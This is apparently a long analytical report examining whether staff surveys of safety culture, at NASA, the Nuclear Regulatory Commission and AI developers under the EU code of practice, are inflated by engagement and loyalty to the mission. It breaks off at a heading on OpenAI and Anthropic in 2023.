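The largest collection of data on actual incidents is in *The Relationship Between Engagement at Work and Organizational Outcomes*, by the polling company Gallup. It covers 183,806 business and work units in 347 organizations, with about 3.35 million employees. Sixty-two of those organizations supplied safety records, such as lost working days, compensation claims or counts of incidents. The median difference in safety incidents between the most and least engaged quarters of units was 63%. For patient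 safety incidents, reported by ten healthcare organizations, it was 58%.

Those percentages make the relationship sound stronger than it is. Gallup lists customer loyalty among the four outcomes most closely related to engagement, with a corrected correlation of 0.28 across organizations and 0.21 within a typical one. Workplace accidents are not among the four, so their correlation with engagement should be weaker. Engagement would then account for less than 8% of the variation in accidents across organizations and less than 5% within one. The most and least engaged units can differ by a large percentage in accidents even when other factors explain most of the variation.

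Gallup also sells the survey, a set of twelve questions known as the Q12. Nobody may use the questions without its written consent, and Gallup (2026) advertises them as a way to find where engagement is breaking down. The data come from clients who chose to measure engagement, and they are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the calculations. In Gallup's favour, it included every study it had, published or not, so it did not simply leave out disappointing results. It also measured engagement before the outcomes in about half of the organizations. Gallup states that the report does not directly address causality.

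None of the twelve questions mentions safety. They are about things like clear expectations, recent praise, a supervisor who cares, a best friend at work and a company mission that makes the job feel important. If this questionnaire predicts accidents, predicting accidents is not enough to show that a questionnaire measures safety. A safety culture survey could also predict them only because it reflects how well people get on with their managers.

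A score on friendship and praise could predict accidents for several reasons. Engaged workers may concentrate better. Units that keep their staff have fewer beginners, and beginners probably get hurt more often. Managers who praise good work may also be the ones who maintain the equipment. Accidents can also damage morale, although this explanation is weaker where Gallup measured engagement before the accidents. Some of the difference may exist only in the records. A worker who likes the company may return sooner after spraining an ankle, or not file a claim, which lowers the count of lost days without making the workplace safer.

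### How well safety climate predicts behaviour and accidents

Safety climate scores predict safe behaviour fairly well when the same people report both. *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale* reports a correlation of 0.773 between safety climate and workers' own tendency to behave safely, among 1,570 people. *Association of safety climate with safety performance in pre-hospital emergency health services* reports a standardized coefficient of 0.480, so safety climate accounted for about 23% of the variation in emergency workers' safety performance. That coefficient is almost identical to the miners' correlation between safety climate and job satisfaction. The samples are too different for a real comparison, but a safety score should track safe behaviour more closely than it tracks job satisfaction, and it isn't clear that it always does.

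Accidents are harder to predict. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that staff in better safety climates complied more with safety rules and took more part in safety activities. Across the 28 studies with injury data, though, the link between safety climate and injuries was not significant. It was strongest in studies that measured safety climate before counting injuries. *Transport company safety climate* found no direct relationship between 339 drivers' views of the safety climate and their crashes. But drivers who saw a better climate took fewer risks, and those who took fewer risks had fewer crashes.

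Christian and colleagues (2009) reached a more favourable result in a meta-analysis. Safety knowledge and safety motivation were most closely related to safe behaviour, with safety climate just behind. Of the factors they compared, group safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. That fits Zohar's argument that workers learn priorities from what they see around them, and it is the best general evidence here that safety climate scores measure something beyond morale. How much more they measure is unclear, since a group's shared opinion of its manager could also predict accidents.

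Clarke returned to the question in 2010 with a meta-analysis that included work attitudes. Job satisfaction and commitment to the organization explained part, but not all, of the link between safety climate and safe behaviour. A good safety climate may therefore lead to safe work partly by making workers more satisfied. If so, a researcher who removes satisfaction to get a "pure" safety score would also remove part of what the score is supposed to capture.

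### Correcting too much

Statisticians call this mistake *over-control*. A company worried about the halo effect might ask its analysts to adjust the safety score for engagement. They would predict each team's safety score from its engagement, subtract that prediction, and report the remainder. Whether this improves the score depends on why safety scores and engagement were correlated.

In two hypothetical companies, the safety score and the engagement score correlate at 0.48, as safety climate and satisfaction did among the miners.

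At the first company, safe practice is the only thing that affects both scores. Teams that handle safety well notice it, so safe practice correlates with the safety score at 0.80. They are also proud of it, and pride makes their work more absorbing, so safe practice correlates with engagement at 0.60. The two scores therefore correlate at 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48.

At the second company, affection for the employer raises both scores. It correlates at 0.60 with the safety score and at 0.80 with engagement, so the two scores again correlate at 0.48 (0.60 × 0.80). Safe practice correlates at only 0.50 with the safety score and is unrelated to affection or engagement.

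The quality of the adjusted score depends on three correlations:

adjusted correlation with safe practice = (safety score with safe practice − safety score with engagement × engagement with safe practice) ÷ √(1 − (safety score with engagement)²)

For the first company, this is (0.80 − 0.48 × 0.60) ÷ 0.877, or 0.58. For the second, it is (0.50 − 0.48 × 0) ÷ 0.877, or 0.57.

| | Safe practice causes pride | Affection raises both scores |
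|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the safety and engagement scores | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Safety score's correlation with safe practice, unadjusted | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Safety score's correlation with safe practice, adjusted | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The adjustment cuts the share of the score's variation that reflects safe practice from 64% to 34% at the first company, but raises it from 25% to about 32% at the second. An analyst with only the two staff surveys would see the same 0.48 at both companies and could not tell whether the adjustment had helped or hurt.

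The formula also shows that the adjustment can easily make the safety score worse. With the two scores correlated at 0.48, this happens whenever engagement's correlation with safe practice is more than about a quarter of the safety score's. If the safety score correlates with safe practice at 0.50, engagement's correlation needs to be only above 0.13. Gallup's accident data suggest a modest link between engagement and safety, but it could well be stronger than that. The adjustment avoids this problem only if engagement has almost nothing to do with how carefully people work, and most of the research in this area suggests otherwise.

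Subtracting engagement from a safety culture score gives the same result whether safe practice causes engagement or engagement causes safe practice. If absorbed employees read test logs more carefully, the subtraction removes the effect of one of the causes of careful work. Gallup reports that its twelve questions correlate at 0.91 with the combined score from much longer employee surveys, and takes this as evidence that they capture the general factor. Subtracting engagement may therefore also remove from the score nearly everything a good employer does, including whatever it does for safety.

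A hypothetical Team C at the AI company in the opening example has held back a model twice, as Team A has, but unlike Team A it is proud of having done so. It scores 4.4 on safety and 4.8 on engagement, the same as Team B, which has never stopped anything. Any adjustment based on those two scores would lower Teams B and C by the same amount and leave both behind Team A, whose engagement score is 3.1. That ranking would be right for Team B but wrong for Team C, which has held back a model as often as Team A.

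Social exchange probably explains less of the overlap at an AI developer than in a quarry. Miners benefit personally when their employer is careful, whereas the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall mostly on people outside the company. An engineer whose launch slips by a month has not been protected in a way that calls for anything in return, and she may well be annoyed. Pride in working somewhere responsible could still make safety raise engagement, but employees can feel that pride because they believe in the company's stated mission, without any evidence that its practices are safe.

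## Commitment to the mission at NASA after the Columbia accident

An organization can neglect safety even when its people believe deeply in its mission, and NASA is a well-documented example. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

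### The "perfect place"

The board traced that culture to the 1960s, when NASA's staff believed they were part of a historic struggle with the Soviet Union. Reaching the Moon gave the agency what the board called a "can-do" culture. It also gave NASA an image as a "perfect place", which the board thought kept employees from recognizing the agency's faults for decades. This resembles the halo effect that Thorndike described, with the Moon landings as its source.

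NASA had reformed its management after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The board found that several of the old practices had returned by the time of the Columbia accident. Managers worried too little when equipment behaved unexpectedly, the safety program was "silent", and there was pressure to keep to the launch schedule.

The shuttle's record did not show this, since it had flown 87 missions without losing another crew. In September 2001 a senior NASA official, William Readdy, testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He credited its record to the "quality and dedication" of managers and staff. They probably were dedicated, but Columbia was lost less than a year and a half later.

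Some engineers raised serious concerns about Columbia's condition within a day of launch, according to *Self evaluation tool*, a guide to the accident from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. They wanted images of the damaged wing in orbit, and managers did not obtain them. But according to *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, the board found that engineers with safety concerns were intimidated into silence.

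The board blamed budget and schedule pressure as well as devotion to the mission. The shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers were rushing to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told PBS that the program had come to emphasize cost and schedule. The can-do culture also lowered the chances of failure, because its highest value was attention to detail. So the accident shows that a devoted workforce can have weak safety practices, but it can't show how much the devotion contributed.

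### A staff survey one year later

In February 2004 NASA hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a Californian consulting firm, to assess and then change its culture. The five-year contract was worth up to $10 million, according to Government Executive's *Culture crash* (2004). BST therefore had a commercial interest in finding problems it could fix and in later finding that it had fixed them.

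NASA's headquarters emailed staff at all 11 of the agency's locations and asked them to complete BST's anonymous online survey. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reports that 45.2% of the agency's federal employees responded. Response rates ranged from 24.5% at the Goddard Space Flight Center to 55.1% at the Johnson Space Center. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose staff are not federal employees, the rate was 14.4%.

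The people who replied resembled the whole workforce in age, occupation and length of service, and the earliest and latest replies differed on only one scale. Neither check shows what the majority who did not reply thought. One clue is that the 2.6% of respondents who would not name their unit gave lower scores on every scale, by a quarter of a point on average. BST called this difference a "red flag". BST also left out contractors, who did much of the work on the shuttle, although interviewees said that contractors were a key part of NASA's culture.

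The survey had 11 scales, six of which were not specific to safety. BST included those six because it believes that fairness, support and teamwork influence safety. The survey also included about 30 questions written for NASA. Staff answered on a five-point scale, and BST converted the averages to percentiles by comparing them with those of 222 other organizations that had taken the survey.

| Scale | What it covers | NASA's percentile |
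|---|---|---|
| Approaching others | Whether staff would speak to a co-worker who compromises safety | 98 |
| Reporting | Whether staff report incidents and deviations | 97 |
| Work group relations | Respect and help among co-workers | 92 |
| Teamwork | How well work groups function | 88 |
| Social efficacy | Ability to argue a position with peers | 88 |
| Leader-member exchange | Strength of the relationship with one's supervisor | 83 |
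| Safety climate | How far the organization values safety | 78 |
| Procedural justice | Fairness of supervisors | 77 |
| Management credibility | Honesty, judgment and consistency of management | 77 |
| Upward communication | Quantity and quality of communication about safety to superiors | 62 |
| Perceived organizational support | Whether the organization cares about its employees | 46 |

NASA's scores varied more clearly with whom the questions concerned than with whether they were about safety. Staff rated their dealings with peers very highly and the organization above them much lower. NASA scored near the top on one of the three scales that BST classed as specific to safety, comfortably above average on another, and only a little above average on the third, upward communication. An engineer would apparently tell a colleague that a procedure was unsafe more readily than she would tell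 her manager.

Staff gave NASA a fairly good score for valuing safety, yet they did not think the agency cared about them. Such a wide spread would be surprising if one general opinion of NASA had determined every answer. But safety climate overlapped with general climate across locations. The published averages for the 11 locations imply a correlation of 0.76 between safety climate and perceived organizational support, though with so few locations the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.93. NASA warned readers not to make too much of small differences in the results, and most locations scored alike.

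### Loyalty to the work and to the agency

BST had no scale for belief in the mission, and its evidence of it comes mainly from interviews with more than 120 people, who showed strong dedication to the agency's work. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) reports that the assessment found a "very solid foundation" of employees passionate about the mission. BST observed "much less commitment to the organization itself", which it linked to the low score for organizational support.

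BST also noted that NASA had ranked first among federal agencies in a 2003 survey of the best places to work. That same year, investigators blamed NASA's culture for the deaths of seven people. The survey found strengths in teamwork, strategic management and the match between employees' skills and the mission. It also identified leadership as something to improve at every NASA center, which the ranking alone did not show.

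The interviews showed a problem that a rating can miss. More than once, someone waited to speak until the others had left a group session, or handed over a written note. These comments were usually about barriers to communication. The survey scores for upward communication were consistent with them, but the private comments and notes are more convincing, because affection for an employer doesn't explain why someone would be afraid to speak in front of colleagues.

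Some of the extra questions were about conflicts between safety and other goals, which was Zohar's test of a safety climate. Staff clearly thought that budget constraints compromised engineering and safety. They did not firmly agree that schedule was less important than mission safety, or that people still worry about departures from specifications when the equipment works. They also saw the least consistency between words and actions at the levels of management furthest above them. These answers were much less favorable than the 78th-percentile score for safety climate, although the comparison is loose because BST had no answers from other organizations to its NASA questions.

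The average safety climate score also rose with rank, from 3.89 among staff without management duties to 4.21 among executives. Scores for organizational support and management credibility did too. BST thought senior people were further removed from front-line perceptions. Executives may also have been rating their own work.

### What the timing does to the scores

BST surveyed NASA a year after the accident, when everyone had heard about safety for months. The space shuttle and space station programs scored highest on safety climate, at 4.09 each. The shuttle program also scored highest on upward communication. BST suggested that the attention after the accident explained this, and warned that a favourable climate after an incident does not guarantee real improvement. It concluded that the current safety climate was strong, but the underlying culture still had to change.

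A program that has just had a disaster can therefore have the best safety climate scores. There is no score from before the accident for comparison, because NASA had not surveyed the whole agency's culture for many years. The 2004 results are evidence that staff could be both devoted to their work and hesitant to bring concerns to management. They can't show what a survey in 2002 would have found, or whether it would have served as a warning.

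Later results are less informative. Malik's *Outside Firm Says NASA's Culture is Improving* (2004) reports that in August 2004 BST's chairman, Thomas Krause, said communication had definitely improved. BST was then working at three centers, where it planned a new assessment that September. In a later announcement, carried in SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*, BST claimed "solid, measurable progress" but gave no scores. According to Cowing (2005), NASA ended the five-year contract at the end of June 2005, after about a year and a half.

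The second round would have been hard to interpret even with published scores. Government Executive reported that after the first results came out, NASA's associate deputy administrator James Jennings said, "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people". He may have meant managers who silenced their staff, but an employee deciding how to answer the next survey could easily have taken it as a threat to their own job.

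### Engagement and safety at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, has the repeated measurements that NASA lacks. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, has commissioned a survey of the agency's staff every few years since 1998. In 2015 the consulting firm Willis Towers Watson invited 3,670 employees to take part, and 2,561 replied. In 2020, when the agency was smaller, 2,132 of 2,802 replied.

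Both surveys include an engagement index and a safety index. The engagement questions cover topics such as pride in working for the agency, a sense of accomplishment and thoughts of leaving. The nine safety questions cover the NRC's safety culture, its commitment to public safety and its security mission, and how managers handle reported safety issues.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) gives the correlation between the two indexes as 0.784, so they shared about 61% of their variation. That correlation is higher than any between engagement and safety scores in the hospital studies. The content of the questions probably accounts for some of it. The NRC's mission is to protect the public, so someone who is proud to work there is unlikely to rate its commitment to public safety poorly.

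Despite that correlation, the two indexes did not always move together. Engagement rose between 2012 and 2015 according to the 2015 survey report, though the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) later described it as stable. Over the same period, results became significantly worse on five of the safety questions and improved on only two. Both indexes fell from 2015 to 2020, when the agency was going through many changes of leadership and organization. Results were significantly worse on four of the six engagement questions and five of the nine safety questions.

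The correlation of 0.784 does not rule out such a divergence. It shows how strongly employees who scored higher than their colleagues on one measure tended to score higher on the other in the same survey. The correlation will be high if staff who like the agency rate everything about it higher than their less happy colleagues do. It can stay high even if everyone's confidence in how the agency handles safety concerns drops by ten points.

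At the NRC, staff lost confidence in the Differing Professional Opinions Program, the agency's formal process for employees who disagree with a technical decision. This would have worried the Columbia board. In 2015 only 49% thought that senior management supported the program, ten points fewer than in 2012, and only 31% thought that using it would not harm their career. In the same survey the agency's score for mission and objectives rose to ten points above the average for American organizations. That score measures whether staff understand the mission, which they can do without being enthusiastic about it. Still, an agency that looked only at the mission score would have missed the loss of trust in its process for disagreement.

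An internal NRC study also supports the staff's doubts. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that employees in the study feared reprisals for raising concerns, and some said the agency had passed them over for promotion. However, the study isn't fully independent of the survey because it drew partly on the inspector general's survey results, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

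The 2020 results give two more signs that the safety index measured something besides engagement. First, Willis Towers Watson found that attitudes to management were the best predictor of both indexes, but the next best predictors differed. For safety they were how the agency handled differing views and its objectives and plans, and for engagement they were respect and training. Second, senior and middle managers scored at least ten points above the agency average on the safety index and in every other category except engagement. If the safety index measured only how much people liked working at the NRC, rank should have affected engagement about as much.

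### How devotion could raise a safety score

Neither agency's survey measured belief in the mission separately, so the argument that such belief could inflate a safety score relies on general research on loyalty and work.

The most direct route is through *organizational identification*, the feeling of being one with an organization, so that its successes and failures feel like one's own. Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth tested a questionnaire for it in 1992 on 297 alumni of a religious college for men. One statement on the questionnaire is that criticism of the college feels like a personal insult. Alumni identified more strongly with the college if they thought it was prestigious and distinctive. Alumni who identified more strongly also gave it more money and were more willing to recommend it to their children.

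Someone who takes criticism of her employer personally will find it unpleasant to report that its managers cut corners, and she may give them the benefit of the doubt in a survey without noticing. Mael and Ashforth did not test this, and former students relate to a college differently than engineers relate to an agency. But in their study, former students who saw their college as more prestigious identified with it more strongly, and few employers have had more prestige than NASA after the Moon landings.

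Loyal employees may also deliberately distort the truth. In 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell published two surveys of working people on unethical pro-organizational behaviour, their term for misconduct intended to help the employer. They asked, for example, whether respondents would misrepresent the truth to make the organization look good, or withhold negative information about its products from customers. They expected people who identified more strongly with their employer to be more willing to do such things, but the results supported this only for those who also believed strongly in returning favours.

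This finding complicates the social exchange theory from the last section, in which grateful workers thank a careful employer by working safely. They might also thank it by protecting its reputation, and a generous answer about safety is an easy way to do that if a staff survey goes to the board, a regulator or the press. The two surveys asked about people's own willingness to mislead, which some respondents presumably understated, and neither concerned safety. They make it plausible that workers give generous answers about safety to protect their employer, but they don't show how often this happens.

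Devotion to the work itself may have different effects from devotion to the employer. In 2009 Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson published a study of zookeepers, who are often well educated and badly paid. They interviewed 23 and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who saw their work as a calling found it more meaningful and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. People who feel this way might accept long hours before a launch without complaint. They might also see fatigue or time pressure as part of the job when others would report it as a hazard, so their safety scores could be too high.

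But the same keepers also held their zoo to a higher standard. They saw caring for the animals as a moral duty and expected management to share it. Such an employee might rate her employer lower for a lapse that a less devoted colleague would overlook, and might be the first to object to it. Her devotion would then make the organization safer but lower its survey score.

NASA's results fit this second possibility at least as well as the first. Its staff were committed to the technical work and much less to the agency, and some of its engineers raised the alarm about Columbia almost immediately. Staff also scored near the top for their willingness to speak to colleagues about safety. They scored low on communication with superiors, which depends on how managers respond as well as on how much employees care. If the engineers had cared less about the mission, they might have given fewer of the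 warnings that NASA's managers ignored.

At an AI developer, then, enthusiasm for the mission could push a safety score in either direction. Staff devoted to the company may rate it too kindly, while staff devoted to getting the technology right may rate it harshly. If a survey combines the two in a single question about the mission, the company could not tell which kind of devotion its staff have.

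## What staff surveys at AI developers ask and what European rules expect

European rules already give AI developers a reason to survey their staff about safety. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, such as threats to public health or security. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter, companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure lists a good result in an anonymous staff survey as one sign of it.

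### The survey in Measure 8.3

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture, in a chapter drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The right-hand column of the table, which is not part of the code, lists evidence that does not depend on how staff feel.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Evidence besides staff opinion |
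|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Messages and meetings in which they did so |
| Staff can communicate about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Minutes that record objections and replies |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay rules and reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | For knowledge, the policy and the framework; for comfort, none |
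| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Case files |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Dated notices |
| The company does not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities | Personnel records |

The list ends with "and/or", so a company could rely on the survey alone or never run one. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for managing risk, sets out detailed conditions, such as assigning oversight to a board committee, and a company that meets them is presumed to comply. Measure 8.3 has no equivalent and sets no response rate, wording or pass mark for the survey.

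The chapter is far stricter about tests of AI models, which must be scientifically rigorous. A company might demonstrate this with large enough samples, significance tests and controls for confounding variables. Employee engagement is an obvious confounding variable in a survey of safety culture, but Measure 8.3 doesn't require companies to control for it.

The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still show in other ways that they comply with the Act. In September 2026 the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

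The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that the requests about safety covered security, independent evaluations of models and monitoring after release, and does not mention risk culture. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

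The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives some guidance on risk culture. It interprets the group of measures that includes 8.3, but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and covers risk culture in less depth. It sets priorities for every measure but provides a detailed checklist only for 8.1. Developers may therefore have to work out for themselves what a credible staff survey looks like.

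### Knowledge of the channels and the framework

The survey in Measure 8.3 covers three things, and morale affects some more than others. Whether staff know the reporting channels is a question of fact, but morale can still influence how they respond to a statement like "I know how to report a concern", because someone who trusts her company may assume she would find the right person. A quiz about the channels removes most of that problem.

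Suppose a company asks staff to pick the correct channel from four options, and 70% get it right. If those who don't know guess at random, a quarter of them will be right, so the share who know is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. If 85% had said beforehand that they knew the channel, that would be 25 percentage points of overconfidence. The company could then check whether the overconfidence was greater among its most enthusiastic staff.

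Outsiders often can't check the answers to such a quiz because the policies aren't public. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who want to report risks, found that five of six developers had not published their whistleblowing policy. Staff can also pass the quiz and still have good reason not to use a channel they know about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic had released its own policy, reported that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

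A company can test whether staff understand its framework in the same way. Signatories' frameworks must describe the tiers of risk that help decide whether a model is acceptable, the safeguards for each tier, the points that trigger extra tests and the division of responsibility. The company could write a quiz question about each of these. Members of Team B, who admire their founders, might be certain that safety comes first without knowing what should happen when a model reaches a higher tier.

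Engaged employees may well score higher on such a quiz because they are more likely to have read the framework. The correlation would then reflect real knowledge rather than a halo effect, since enthusiasm alone can't supply a correct answer. In this case, adjusting the safety score for engagement would remove a real difference in what employees know.

The bigger difficulty is that some frameworks are too vague for a quiz to have correct answers. Staff can't be expected to know who may stop a launch, for example, if the company hasn't decided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies. Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

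Frameworks also change. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, so an employee who carefully learned version 2.2 might give outdated answers.

### Comfort in raising concerns

Questions about how comfortable staff feel raising concerns have no correct answer. They are also the part of the survey most likely to reflect general goodwill, because most people would find it easier to bring bad news to a boss they like. That ease may help safety, but a company could raise the score by hiring friendlier managers, even if those managers never delayed a launch.

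The wording also doesn't specify whom staff would raise the concern with. NASA's staff spoke up more readily to colleagues than to superiors, and a single question about "raising concerns" would not distinguish the two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's survey was more revealing because it covered consequences for people's careers.

Staff may also rate their comfort with speaking up without ever having had to do it. Members of Team B have never had to tell a vice-president that a launch would be late, so they can easily imagine it going well. Team A's lead has done it, and her team may know that it was unpleasant. If Team A marked a 3 for comfort and Team B a 5, the team with the better record of speaking up would have the lower score.

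Some discomfort has little to do with the company's culture. An engineer who worries about trade secrets law, for example, might feel uncomfortable however supportive her manager is. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter thought the law protected whistleblowers too weakly. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for disclosures about AI, with an option to communicate anonymously.

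Using the survey as evidence of compliance would also give loyal employees a reason to answer generously. Signatories have to document their measures against systemic risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, and a survey of risk culture would presumably count. Even if anonymity removed employees' fear of punishment, they would still want to help the company.

The indicator on reporting channels offers a partial check on survey answers. If 90% of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and nobody has used the channels through two years of hurried launches, the company should find out why. There may have been nothing to report, staff may settle problems informally with their managers, or people who say they are comfortable in a questionnaire may not speak up in a real dispute. The surveys also miss anyone who resigned over safety, because only current staff answer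 them.

### A survey run from outside the companies

AIWI runs its own survey of people at AI developers, which it designed with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core part takes five minutes and an extended part another ten. AIWI lists four topics:

- awareness of concerns that staff could raise
- barriers to speaking up
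- how companies evaluate concerns
- channels for disclosure

Engagement, job satisfaction and belief in the mission are not on the list. Unless the questionnaire includes them anyway, nobody can use the results to separate views on safety from morale. The listed topics are fairly resistant to the influence of morale, though. Channels are a matter of fact, and people answer a question about barriers by naming specific obstacles, which someone in a good mood is more likely to forgive than to overlook.

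AIWI also tries to remove respondents' motive for protecting their employer. It tells them that it does not compare or rank companies, so making their employer look better or worse achieves nothing. All the questions are optional, including where the respondent works. As a result, the survey can't produce a score for any one company. People who don't name their employer may also be the most worried, as they seem to have been at NASA, so a breakdown by company could leave some of them out.

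An anonymous survey open to anyone with the link needs a way to keep out impostors. AIWI recruits through what it calls verified entry points, asks about details that only insiders would know, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. These checks are sensible, but the page promises "no metadata collection" while also describing how AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean only metadata that could identify someone, but a cautious employee could read the promise differently and close the page.

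Who chooses to reply affects AIWI's survey more than morale does. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 200 (10%) are afraid to raise concerns. If 6% of the frightened staff reply and 2% of the others, AIWI receives 12 replies from the first group and 36 from the second, and 25% of respondents appear to be afraid. If fear keeps people away, so that only 1% of the frightened staff reply, AIWI receives 2 replies from them and the share falls to about 5%. A survey by a whistleblowing charity could plausibly attract people with grievances, but it could also deter anyone who worries about being seen on its website, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

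AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public. Even without company scores, the report could show whether staff across the industry know their reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. It would be of limited use for judging whether a given developer's safety score is inflated.

### Grading companies without asking their staff

Other assessments leave out morale almost entirely because they don't survey staff. The best known is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that the companies answered about themselves. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

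One indicator in the Index is close to the question about comfort in Measure 8.3. It covers whether a company's climate makes employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI. It is based on how leaders behave, what third parties have found and what happened in past incidents, which has the advantage of including events that staff might excuse. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for instance, scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

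Unlike a staff survey, the company survey is answered on the company's behalf by someone with an interest in making it look good. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Only five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a company gains a little by answering.

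The halo effect can also influence the graders, since an expert who sees one developer as the responsible one may grade it higher in every category. The published grades are consistent with one another. Converted to numbers, the grades for governance and accountability correlate at 0.95 with those for sharing information and at 0.77 with those for current harms, which rely heavily on benchmark tests of the models. With nine companies, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

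A halo effect is only one possible explanation. Careful companies may well be better at all of these things, and some of the nine publish so little that they get low grades everywhere. The institute also limits any halo effect by having reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. But outside reviewers may still share the bias that affects staff, and the institute says its focus on documented practices may undervalue factors such as safety culture.

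Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed risk culture from documents alone. They scored each framework on 65 criteria from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Risk culture is one of six parts of their governance section, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance as a whole.

A grade of this kind measures what a company has promised in writing. A firm commitment scores higher than a vague one, whether or not the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. A company with good habits but a sparse document would score badly, and a company could raise its culture score by rewriting a few paragraphs.

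Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Developer | Risk governance in the published framework, Stelling and colleagues | Governance and accountability, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

Google DeepMind comes last of the five in one column and third in the other. The institute's grade differs in including a company's legal structure and whistleblowing record, and in using more recent evidence. Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary wording, which they find more often in Google DeepMind's framework than in Meta's. Readers who took the columns as measures of safety culture could reach very different conclusions about the same company, depending on which column they used.

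The two assessments agree on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in its material on safety frameworks, and AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third of the 12 in SaferAI's ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that readers can check them, but a staff survey wouldn't have this conflict of interest.

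Both methods also give one grade to a whole company. Team A and Team B would get the same grade because they share a framework, a whistleblowing policy and a chief executive. The teams differ in what they did when a test result was unclear, which a published framework does not record. A staff survey can at least report teams separately.

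## Loyalty, mission and safety criticism at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–2026

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a staff survey that covers both safety and morale. Outsiders must rely on letters, resignations and dismissals, and the best-documented ones come from OpenAI and Anthropic. These events don't measure what staff in general think, because nobody asked a representative sample the same question. The people who speak out choose to do so, usually because they feel strongly or have already left.

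The events still allow a rough check on whether one general feeling about the company determines everything its staff think about it. If it did, loyal employees would praise the company's safety, and critics of its safety would care little about its mission. Several of the best-known critics since 2023 don't fit that pattern.

### The November 2023 letter

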